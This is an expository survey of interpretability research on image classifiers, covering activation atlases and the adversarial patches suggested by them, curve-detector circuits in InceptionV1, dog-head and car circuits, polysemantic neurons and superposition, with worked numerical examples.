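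OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that a patch of noodles in the corner of a picture made the network classify a frying pan as a wok 45 percent of the time, while some other patches succeeded up to 93 percent of the time. The baseball patch works because a detector responds similarly to two unrelated things. Noodles don't look like any part of a wok, but the training set probably contains more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. OpenAI considers this kind of error especially relevant to fairness and bias, because the network has learned something that correlates with the right answer without causing it.

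Carter and colleagues made cautious claims about their patches. They tested one network, found no ideas for patches in some class comparisons, and found that some pictures from the atlas had no effect when used as patches. Patches optimized by computer to fool a network work far more reliably. The patches from the atlas were interesting mainly because people had designed them from an understanding of the model.

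The noise control does not show, however, how often an ordinary object that the atlas had not suggested would change the classification from grey whale to shark. A later automated search gives some idea of how rare effective patches are. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) selected patches from 265,457 natural images by how closely the classifier's activations for them resembled those for computer-optimized patches. They paired each ImageNet class with the five classes that the network most often confused it with, and chose ten patches per pair. Of these 50,000 patches, 6.9 percent had a success rate of at least 50 percent. By comparison, an average success rate of 40 percent for ten patches designed by hand is respectable, although the conditions differed.

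Casper and colleagues also tried to turn items of clothing into traffic objects, such as fire engines, but only one patch in 1,000 reached the same level. Whales and sharks, or snorkels and scuba divers, are much more closely related, so the choice of pairs probably explains some of the 2019 result. Very similar classes can also be difficult. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) found no evidence that feature visualization could suggest a useful patch for turning Indian elephants into African ones.

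### What the averages hide

Each picture in an atlas represents an average, which may not match anything the network computed. If one cell contains the vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10), their average is (5, 5), and the picture will blend two patterns that never occurred together. A small group of unusual vectors can also have too little effect on the average to show up in the picture. Smaller cells reduce both problems but produce more pictures than a person can take in. Carter and colleagues compare choosing the cell size to choosing the bar width in a histogram, and in some of their maps the grid becomes finer as the viewer zooms in.

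Carter and colleagues tried clustering the vectors in the original space, which would seem a safer way to decide which ones to average. They tested k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to the average of its group; a version called spherical k-means; and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. They rejected all three because the resulting pictures looked worse to them and were harder to interpret. A flat layout also lets a viewer zoom in while everything keeps its place. These are good reasons to use it in a browsing tool, but clearer pictures are not necessarily more accurate, and Carter and colleagues left the choice between the methods open.

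In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) objected that averaging within a distorted layout adds errors, so they worked in the original activation space instead. They sorted 300,000 activation vectors by length into 70 overlapping ranges, clustered each range with DBSCAN, and drew a line between any two clusters that shared vectors, which produced a graph instead of a map. At mixed4c, one cluster of 381 vectors, whose top classes were "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig", led to two branches. The pictures along one branch showed animal legs, and those along the other resembled human faces.

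Rathore and colleagues marked the same vectors on UMAP and t-SNE layouts and found them scattered over the whole plane, so a reader of an atlas could not have found the branches. To check that the branches were real, they compared the branches with about 86,000 neighboring vectors and found separable clusters. Their method therefore removes the errors that come from averaging across a distorted layout, but it still depends on settings such as how far the ranges overlap and how close two vectors must be to count as neighbors.

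The atlas is sensitive to the settings of UMAP or t-SNE as well as to the grid. Even the same settings can produce different maps. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two UMAP layouts made with the same settings. One class appears to split another in two in only one of the layouts.

### Comparing samples, layers and models

An atlas shows only patterns that occur in its sample. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, which suggests that the main regions appear without the full million. Rare patterns can be missing even from the larger sample. Mixed4c has 196 positions per image, so a pattern that fills one position in one image out of 10,000 would contribute, on average, less than one vector to the atlas. An atlas made from ordinary photographs also cannot show how the network reacts to very different images.

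In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) criticized atlases for relying on random samples, requiring a lot of computation, and ignoring the connections between layers. Their system uses all 1.2 million ImageNet training images. For each image, they recorded the neurons with the highest peak activations, then counted how often each neuron was recorded across the images in a class. Each dot on their UMAP map is a class, positioned by these counts.

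Atlases of different layers are hard to compare because each has its own layout, so similar features can end up in unrelated places. In Summit, Hohman and colleagues also addressed this problem by starting each layer's layout from the previous layer's, which let them follow a class through the network. "Horsecart" began near machines such as harvesters and snowplows, moved close to bison and oxen in the middle layers, and finally returned to the machines.

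Next to the map, Summit draws a graph of the neurons most active for a class and the strongest connections between them. For "tench", a freshwater fish, the early layers had detectors for fingers, hands and people, and the first fish detectors appeared only at mixed4d. Most of the training photographs show someone holding the fish, which convincingly explains the hand and people detectors, but Hohman and colleagues did not test this by removing the hands. They also had to exclude five neurons that fired strongly whatever the image, including one that responded to the picture's frame, because their high activity made them seem important to many classes.

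Atlases are harder to compare across models than across layers. Carter and colleagues thought that atlases could not yet help researchers improve their models, partly because they learned so little from comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks. Gilboa and Gur-Ari had more success with two networks that differed more. They trained both to recognize handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its second-to-last layer and the other with 2,048. Both were right 99.0 percent of the time, but fours with a closed top, twos with a loop and sevens with a crossbar formed their own subgroups only in the wider network's atlas.

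The atlases suggested that wide networks keep information their task does not require, which should make them easier to adapt to a new task. Gilboa and Gur-Ari tested this by freezing trained networks of various widths and retraining only the last layer. As predicted, wider networks did much better on the new task, though not on the original one. Part of the gain in one experiment may have come from narrow layers being too small to represent the input.

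*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) maps neurons instead of activation vectors. It places neurons with similar activity close together and colors them by how active they are for a group of images. The layout is the same for every group, so viewers can compare groups directly.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, extended this to different networks and stages of training. They placed the neurons of a reference network so that those with the same top images were close together, then gave every image a position based on the neurons it excites. They placed each neuron from any other network at the average position of its top images. Using this method, they saw a network trained at too high a learning rate lose most of the concepts it had learned. The shared map aligns the networks, provided that they respond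 to the same collection of images.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, used an outside model, CLIP, for the same purpose. CLIP is trained on images and captions, and it places pictures and phrases in one shared space. For each neuron, the researchers cropped the images that activate it most, used a version of CLIP to convert about 30 of the crops to vectors, and averaged the vectors. Anyone can then search a network's neurons by typing a word such as "watermark". Neurons from different layers or models can be compared directly in CLIP's space, and a UMAP map serves only as an overview.

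Dreyer and colleagues found that the class "ox" in a network called ResNet50v2 depended partly on neurons for carts, palm trees and Indian people. They tested this with generated images that contained one or more of these but no ox. Images with only one of the three did not produce scores resembling those for real oxen. When an image contained all three, the network ranked "ox" among its top five answers more than half the time.

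SemanticLens also has an averaging problem, because it places a neuron that responds to both cats and cars somewhere between the two. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measure whether a neuron's top images fall into separate groups. Similarity in CLIP may also differ from similarity in the network being studied. For example, zebras and striped boarfish both have stripes, but a classifier that tells them apart may use the two kinds of stripes differently.

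### Parts and paths

The atlas also doesn't show how activations are built from components. One cell might show a floppy ear on grass and another a floppy ear on a sofa, but nothing indicates that the ear is the same component in both. The atlas can't show combinations that are missing from the sample either. Carter and colleagues vaguely suspected that matrix factorization might help, but offered no solution.

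One partial remedy is to map the influences on a single neuron. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) applies the atlas method to attributions instead of activations and colors each point by how strongly the chosen neuron responds. This shows what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. In neuron 9 of mixed3b, for example, inhibition seems to keep activity moderate when the image contains low-frequency patterns.

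A more general remedy is to map the components of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In a map of these directions, each dot is a possible component, and an activation corresponds to a few dots. Such maps are now common for language models, though researchers treat them cautiously. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, uses UMAP to explore the learned directions but not to define groups.

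These distortions also occur when each dot represents a direction. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined about 65,000 directions in each layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Two directions for music albums were nearest neighbors in the original space, but UMAP misrepresented how close they were. The researchers therefore added a graph, which they built by covering the original points with small balls and connecting any balls that share a point. One ball contained directions for sugar, honey and bees, and so marked a boundary between food and animals. They note that their system depends on automatically written descriptions of the directions, which can be unreliable.

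The same doubt about distance applies to the paths that Carter and colleagues traced across the atlas of mixed4c. One led from water through beaches to rocky cliffs, another from a single person to a crowd, and a third from sharp to blurred plants. They warned that they had drawn these paths on the flat map and did not know what happened along them in activation space. A path that looks smooth on the map could jump between distant regions of that space.

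Later work found continuous structures in the original space. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, grouped learned directions into blocks, so that one concept could occupy a small region of activation space instead of a single line. In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, the regions typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found that neurons for curves at different angles all draw on one continuous region. Smooth variation therefore exists inside this network, but the path from water to cliffs would need a similar check to establish that the network represents it continuously.

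## Curve detectors: a circuit read from the weights

An atlas shows which patterns of activity occur in a layer, but finding out how the network computes them from the previous layer requires reading the weights. First-layer weights are easy to read because each one multiplies a pixel's color value, so a person can view all of a neuron's weights as a small picture. Deeper in the network, each weight connects two neurons and is hard to interpret without knowing what both respond to. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares a trained network to a compiled program that never had any source code. In this comparison, neurons are like variables, weights are like instructions, and a feature visualization is like a memorable variable name.

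### Three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand as rigorously as features. The third, a hypothesis called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

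The researchers called these claims speculative. They modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The researchers had only anecdotal evidence for universality, such as curve detectors in three other image classifiers. They offered much more evidence for the claims about features and circuits, most of it from a few families of neurons in InceptionV1.

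Other researchers disputed even the claim about features. Some argued that image classifiers rely mainly on texture, and others argued that people had misread the neurons that looked meaningful. Curve detectors were a good test case. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain ear or face detectors, and curve detectors fall between the two. Curves are also easy to draw, and their detectors are close enough to the input for a person to trace every connection back to the pixels.

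### What counts as a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of a network. Its nodes are features, each of them a neuron or a direction, and an edge joins two nodes if they are in adjacent layers. Every edge carries a weight taken from the trained network. Between two neurons, this is simply one entry of the weight matrix W. Between a direction n₁ in the earlier layer and a direction n₂ in the later one, both written as rows of numbers, it is

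weight = n₁ W n₂ᵀ

Suppose the earlier layer has neurons a and b, and the later layer has c and d. The weights from a are 3 to c and 1 to d, and those from b are −1 to c and 2 to d. The direction (1, 1) in the earlier layer, which combines a and b equally, has a weight of 3 − 1 = 2 to neuron c. Its weight to the direction (1, 1) in the later layer is the sum of all four weights, 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5.

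A convolutional layer has a separate weight for each relative position of two connected features, so the edge between them carries a small grid of weights. When the earlier feature fires at a given position, a positive weight there excites the later feature and a negative weight inhibits it. A circuit can have fewer than a dozen features or many more. The definition of a circuit includes no cutoff for leaving out weak connections.

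### Ten neurons in mixed3b

InceptionV1's layer mixed3b has ten curve detectors. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover roughly the full circle. They respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in color, and when short lines stick out from it at right angles. The researchers considered several explanations for the response to short lines, including the spokes of wheels and the markings on clocks, but did not favor any of them.

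Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves, and suggest the same list as a toolkit for testing other features. Each kind bears on a different way in which the interpretation could be wrong:

| Evidence | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization produces curves | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves |
| Photographs that excite the neuron contain curves | It behaves differently on real images |
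| Drawn curves excite it, and straight lines and sharp corners do so much less | It needs some other property of photographs, or responds to any line |
| As an image rotates, one detector stops firing and the next starts | The ten neurons detect ten different things |
| The weights leading into it describe a way to detect curves | It has a second, hidden cause of firing |
| Later neurons for circles and spirals use its output | The network uses it for something other than curves |
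| Hand-written weights reproduce its behavior | The explanation leaves out something essential |

The researchers acknowledge that this evidence does not fully rule out that curve detectors also respond to a rare secondary stimulus. The experiments on a single neuron show that some of the evidence is stronger than the rest.

### What makes neuron 3b:379 fire

The team studied neuron 3b:379 (neuron 379 of layer mixed3b) in the most detail. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even with a diversity term. On real photographs, the neuron fires in 11 percent of cases. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, so it is usually far from firing. Among positive values, strong ones are exponentially rarer than weak ones.

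Images sampled at random from different activation levels change gradually. The strongest activations come from curves like the one in the feature visualization. Weaker ones come from curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Values near zero mostly come from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.

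Many of the top photographs show clocks, so the neuron could in principle be a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379, a form of attribution, and used feature visualization to turn these contributions into pictures. The pictures showed that the curves in the photographs, including those of the clocks, made the neuron fire.

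Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, also labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves with an opposing orientation. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of 100 activation units, to include enough of the rare strong responses. The labels matched the activations well, and the strongest activations came almost entirely from images he labeled as curves.

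Some images that Cammarata had not labeled as curves also made neuron 3b:379 fire. The contribution pictures showed faint curves in many of these, and the team suggested that the neuron was better at finding curves than a person. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could not always tell a faint curve from an illusion. However, the contribution pictures are not an independent check on his labels. They show what excites the neurons that feed 3b:379, and many of those detect lines and curves themselves, so the pictures would tend to contain curves whether or not the images did.

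The most serious objection is that nearly all of the neuron's activations are weak, and most images that activate it weakly are not clear curves. Most of the images that count as curves also fall in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all, because that range contains far more images. The team attributed this partly to labeling errors and to the rarity of clear curves.

The team argued that strong activations should count for more because they have more influence on later layers. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on 100 patches and at strength 400 on three. The weak activations add up to 1,000 and the strong ones to 1,200, so three patches supply more than half of the total. Weighted this way, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of 3b:379's expected activation. The team considered this figure conservative and attributed the other 45 percent to labeling errors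 and noisy images. The result supports calling the neuron a curve detector, but the claim that it has no other function depends on that explanation being correct.

### Tuning curves and drawn curves

A tuning curve is a graph of how strongly a neuron responds as one property of the stimulus changes. Neuroscientists use tuning curves to study cells in the visual system, for instance by rotating a bar of light. The OpenAI team took photographs that excited one curve detector, rotated them step by step, and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each neuron's tuning curve was bell-shaped and centered on its own orientation. As one neuron's response fell, its neighbor's rose, as you would expect if the neurons detect rotated versions of the same shape.

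The bumps cover the circle unevenly, with two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found more detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons.

Curves in photographs don't come with a known radius or angle, so the team also drew curves and varied these properties separately. The best of these simple drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the curve's color or filling in the shape made little difference.

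The researchers used drawn angles to test whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the neurons. An angle made of two straight lines activated them somewhat when one line followed the tangent of the preferred curve, and most when the whole corner resembled the curve. Responses grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The neurons also respond partially to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. This too fits the interpretation that they detect curves, since a straight edge is the limit of a curve as its radius grows.

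The team also called the detectors fragile, because changes in a drawing's angle or curvature that a person can barely see shifted the activation by several standard deviations. They found the same problem as early as the network's second layer. They had varied only these two properties of a simple drawing, and they expected that changing individual pixels would reveal worse cases. The description "responds to curves at this orientation" therefore predicts a neuron's broad pattern of responses much better than its response to a particular image.

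### From edges to curves

To trace how the network builds a curve detector, the team had to understand the layers before it. They sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families, using feature visualizations, dataset examples and the weights on either side of each neuron:

| Layer | Neurons | Some of the features |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges at an exact position, contrasts between colors |
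| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of which side is darker |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | Early curves, small circles, triangles, absence of color |
| mixed3b | 480 | Curves, spirals, object boundaries, parting fur, very small heads |

Neurons quickly become more varied after the first layer. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85 percent of the first layer's neurons fall into two simple groups, while the later layer mixed3b has over a dozen complex groups.

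Some of these features come from very simple circuits. A neuron in conv2d1 can respond to an edge regardless of which side is darker because two opposite edge detectors both excite it. Nearly all the large weights into the black-and-white detectors in mixed3a are negative and come from color detectors, so these neurons fire when no color is present. Mixed3a also contains an unexpected family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Such transitions often occur where an object stands in front of a blurred background, and boundary detectors in mixed3b use them as one of several cues.

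Curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from the lines and early curves in mixed3a. The early curve detectors are less precise because they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The team called these extra responses echoes, and the curve detectors in mixed3b do not have them.

### Reading a grid of weights

Many of the curve detectors' connections are 5 by 5 grids of weights. When an early curve detector and a later one have the same orientation, the large positive weights trace the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron thus adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along the larger one. Each piece must lie along the tangent, the curve's direction at that point. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

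An invented 3 by 3 version shows the effect. The later neuron detects arches (∩). It takes input from an early arch detector and an early bowl detector (∪), and has a constant of −1. The last column contains the weights that a detector for curves bulging to the right would have from early detectors of that same shape:

| Row of the grid | Arch to arch | Bowl to arch | Right bulge to right bulge |
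|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 2, 0 | 0, −2, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Middle | 2, −1, 2 | −2, 0, −2 | 0, −1, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |

Suppose an early detector has activation 1 at each of three positions along a curve of its own shape, and 0.5 at each position along a straight line or a curve of the opposite shape. An arch passes through the middle left, top center and middle right of the grid. A bowl passes through the bottom center instead of the top center, and a straight line runs along the middle row. For the arch, the early arch detector contributes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and the early bowl detector contributes 0.5 × (−2 − 2 − 2) = −3.

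| Shape | From early arch detector | From early bowl detector | Sum with constant | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 6 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Straight line | 1.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Bowl | 2 | −4 | −3 | 0 |

Without the negative weights from the bowl detector, the line would produce an activation of 0.5 and the bowl an activation of 1. This kind of inhibition would explain why the echoes disappear in mixed3b.

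The real weights are less tidy. When an early detector is slightly rotated relative to the later one, its positive weights are often strongest on the side of the curve that it matches best. The displayed grids also simplify the computation. In these branches of InceptionV1, a 1 by 1 convolution compresses the channels before the 5 by 5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores a ReLU between them. The contribution pictures for 3b:379 are based on a similar simplification, with its input treated as a weighted sum.

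### Weights that rotate

Turning the arch grid by 90 degrees gives the grid for the right bulge. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this as a case of equivariance, which in mathematics means that

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is an image patch, f(x) is the list of the ten curve detectors' activations, and g is a rotation by a tenth of a full turn. Rotating the patch before running the network has about the same effect as running the network first and moving every activation one place along the list. The corresponding rule for weights is that the weight from neuron a to neuron b stays the same when both are replaced by their rotated versions. Convolution enforces such a rule for shifts in position, but nothing in InceptionV1's design enforces it for rotation.

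The same pattern occurs with other changes to the image. Some families of neurons detect the same thing in different colors or sizes, and deeper layers have many mirror-image pairs. Later neurons can also combine inputs from a family so that they respond the same way to every version. For example, a circle detector takes input from curve detectors at all orientations, each at its proper place around the rim, so its response stays the same when the image is rotated.

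Equivariance makes a circuit much easier to explain, because one template describes many connections. For the curve circuit, it reduces the work about fiftyfold. But researchers still have to search through neurons to find the families, and the copies are not exact, so the template may miss a small exception in one neuron's wiring. For their main illustration, Olah and colleagues used four curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart, that they had selected for their clean weights.

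They also tested whether the pattern would hold in a network designed around it. They trained a network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies each, with tied weights, and the other half were insensitive to rotation. The network classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but its version of mixed3b contained curve detectors, boundary detectors and oriented fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. They compared the neurons only by eye, but they could easily have found something entirely different.

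*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for such patterns. If a network as a whole is equivariant, and its behavior determines its weights in a suitable sense, then its layers must be equivariant too. InceptionV1 satisfies the first condition only loosely. Most photographs have a right way up, so a classifier doesn't need to treat an upside-down dog exactly like an upright one. This may partly explain why InceptionV1's families have gaps and uneven copies.

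### Building the detectors by hand

The most demanding test was to write the circuit from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built what they called an "artificial artificial neural network", with weights chosen by people instead of by training. According to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. The person who wrote the program did so without consulting InceptionV1's weights. It followed the steps the team had inferred, combining edges into rough lines, rough lines into lines and early curves, and lines and early curves into curves.

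The trained circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Cammarata and colleagues tested it and a hand-written version on drawn curves, and found that the hand-written neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. Putting the hand-written neurons into InceptionV1 mostly restored the model's original performance.

This is much better evidence than a plausible reading of the weights, since a vague or mistaken account would be hard to turn into working neurons. It shows that the steps are sufficient to detect curves, but InceptionV1 may also rely on other steps, because two programs can give similar answers in different ways. The trained neurons were also more robust to changes in color and texture. Olah and colleagues had admitted that many of the smaller weights into the curve detectors had no known role, and some of these may provide that robustness.

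The weights leading out of the curve detectors also support the interpretation, since they go to neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, at first seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team decided that it detects tilted circles. The team gave this as an example of how interpretation can be subjective, because abstract shapes begin to give way to objects in mixed4a and someone has to decide which description fits better.

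### The cost of understanding

The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. At that rate, nobody could study all of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons in the same depth, let alone those of a larger network. They replied to this concern that a neuron's main function is usually clear at a glance, and that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors the first time they saw them.

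Olah reported that by 2020 the team considered about 3,000 neurons well understood, covering about 80 percent of the early layers. These figures are the researchers' own judgment, and they spent only a few minutes on some neurons in their survey of early vision. They also described many of the survey's neuron families as categories of convenience. For most neurons, the evidence came mainly from feature visualizations and dataset examples, and was far weaker than the evidence for curve detectors.

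Automatic labels would be quicker, but they have their own problems. Network Dissection, which scores neurons against a fixed list of concepts, matched neuron 372 in mixed3b most closely with cats. The team thought it detected whiskers pointing to the left, which is a better explanation for such an early layer.

### Interpretability as a natural science

Researchers did not agree on how much evidence an interpretability claim needed. Some machine learning researchers wanted benchmarks that score interpretability methods, while researchers in human-computer interaction tended to favor user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed to use the standards of natural science instead, and to study a network much as a biologist studies an organism. They compared the field to what the historian Thomas Kuhn described as science without a paradigm, where researchers do not yet agree on what to study or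 how to judge results. The online journal Distill published the circuits articles as a series of short papers, invited critical comments from experts in neighboring fields, and labeled the series early-stage exploratory research.

On this view, a claim about a circuit has to be falsifiable, which is a stricter requirement than producing a convincing picture. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit a particular weight. If the circuit is small enough, they can derive the prediction mathematically.

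This rigor limits the analysis to a small part of the network. The curve circuit explains how ten neurons detect curves, but it ends at mixed3b, seven blocks before the network's output, and does not explain why InceptionV1 classifies a photograph as a Labrador. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole model into statements about circuits. That would require finding equally readable circuits for object parts and whole objects.

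## Dog heads and cars: circuits for whole objects, and neurons with several meanings

Olah and colleagues also sketched two circuits for whole objects, from deeper in InceptionV1. One recognizes dog heads whichever way they face. The other recognizes cars, and it revealed that a single neuron can have several meanings, which makes many neurons in the network's later layers hard to interpret.

### Dog heads facing left and right

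ImageNet has about a hundred classes for dogs, so InceptionV1 has many neurons that detect dogs. One neuron responds to a dog's head in any pose. Its feature visualization has an impossible geometry, but the photographs that activate it show dog heads.

The circuit behind this kind of neuron spans four layers. For three of them, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. Neurons at the end take positive input from both, so they respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

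The network could have done something much simpler, such as adding up the evidence for eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occur. An invented example shows the difference. Each pathway subtracts the other's evidence from its own and sets negative results to zero, and the union adds the two pathways:

| Image patch | Evidence for left | Evidence for right | Left pathway | Right pathway | Union | Simple sum |
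|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Head facing right | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Jumble of parts | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A simple sum responds most to the jumble, while the union does not respond to it. The real circuit only partly works this way, because eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections.

Neurons that detect a head together with a neck take input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the regions of positive weight extend from the center in different directions for the two kinds of head, which lets the snouts of both kinds converge on the same point.

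This account is more specific than "the neuron detects dogs", and it would be easy to test. If it is right, weakening the left pathway should make the final neurons miss left-facing heads without changing their response to right-facing ones. Olah and colleagues said they would edit the weights in a later article, but their essay doesn't include this test or report what share of the final neurons' activity comes through the two pathways.

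### A car feature spread over dog detectors

One neuron in mixed4c detects cars. Its weights from the previous layer make it respond to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than forming a similar but better car detector.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that the network first separated cars from everything else and then mixed them with dogs in the same neurons. If it had never learned to tell cars from dogs, mixed neurons would have been hard to avoid. The researchers call this mixing superposition and suggest that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as dogs and cars don't occur together, a later layer can tell which one is present from the pattern across several neurons.

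They argued this from geometry and did not measure how well later layers recover the dog or the car. Mixed4d has 16 more neurons than mixed4c, so the cause isn't a drop in the number of neurons, though mixed4d may have more features to store.

### Twenty-five connections behind one weight

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The standard example is 4e:55, the neuron from *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its feature visualizations contain distinct parts, such as whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they concluded that it doesn't detect something subtle that cats and cars share.

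The pose-invariant dog neuron responds to several related cases, but 4e:55 responds to unrelated things, including cat faces and car fronts, which makes its weights ambiguous. Suppose it has a weight of 2 to a later neuron that responds to both sports cars and tabby cats. Car fronts may be evidence for sports cars, and cat faces for tabbies, but the same weight also makes car fronts count as evidence for tabbies. This is probably a side effect that other weights have to cancel. If both neurons have five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them separately.

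Polysemantic neurons are therefore a bigger obstacle to reading circuits than the number of neurons. With enough work, researchers could study 10,000 neurons that each have one meaning, but more work would not let them separate 25 connections that share a weight. *Zoom In* had only preliminary circuits for the later layers, which *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes to the number of polysemantic neurons in those layers.

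### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition relies on the fact that a layer can store more features than it has neurons if it lets their directions overlap. A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions. To store three features, it can point them 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−½, √3/2), c = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation vector is a. Reading out each feature with a dot product gives 1 for a and −½ for each of the others. The two negative values are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero, so the readout is exactly right. It fails when features occur together:

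| Features present | Readout for a, b, c | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| a, b and c | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, the readout finds the right ones at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the layer's activity is the same as for an empty image. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as the three directions. A dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point. If no color can contain more than two of the three, each point stands for only one color.

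How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is independently present in 1 percent of patches, about 1 in 100 patches with at least one of them has more than one. If each is present in 30 percent, the share is about 1 in 3.

A layer of d neurons has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d, so larger layers have far more room for features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that if the feature directions are suitably spread, a ReLU readout can correctly identify every combination of up to roughly √d active features. The limit rises to roughly d divided by the logarithm of the number of features if the readout only has to succeed for nearly all random combinations.

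The triangle cannot occur in exactly this form in InceptionV1, because the network's ReLUs never output negative numbers. If each feature adds its own direction to a layer's activity, no direction can have negative entries, so no two directions can have a negative dot product. A later neuron would instead have to remove positive interference, using inhibitory weights or a negative constant.

### When small networks use superposition

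*Zoom In* inferred superposition from the weights of one large network, whose true features nobody knows. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on invented features instead, so that they could see exactly what each network stored. Each feature was zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list of features x into a smaller layer and then rebuild it:

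h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training minimized the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, or how often a feature is absent. When features were always present, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

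The simplest case, two features in one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the errors when each feature is either 0 or 1 and is independently present with probability p. If the network drops one feature, it makes an error of 1 whenever that feature is present, so the average error is p. If it uses superposition and stores the two in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are present. They then cancel out and the network misses both, so the average error is 2p². With p = 0.1, these errors are 0.1 and 0.02. Superposition is better whenever p is below one half.

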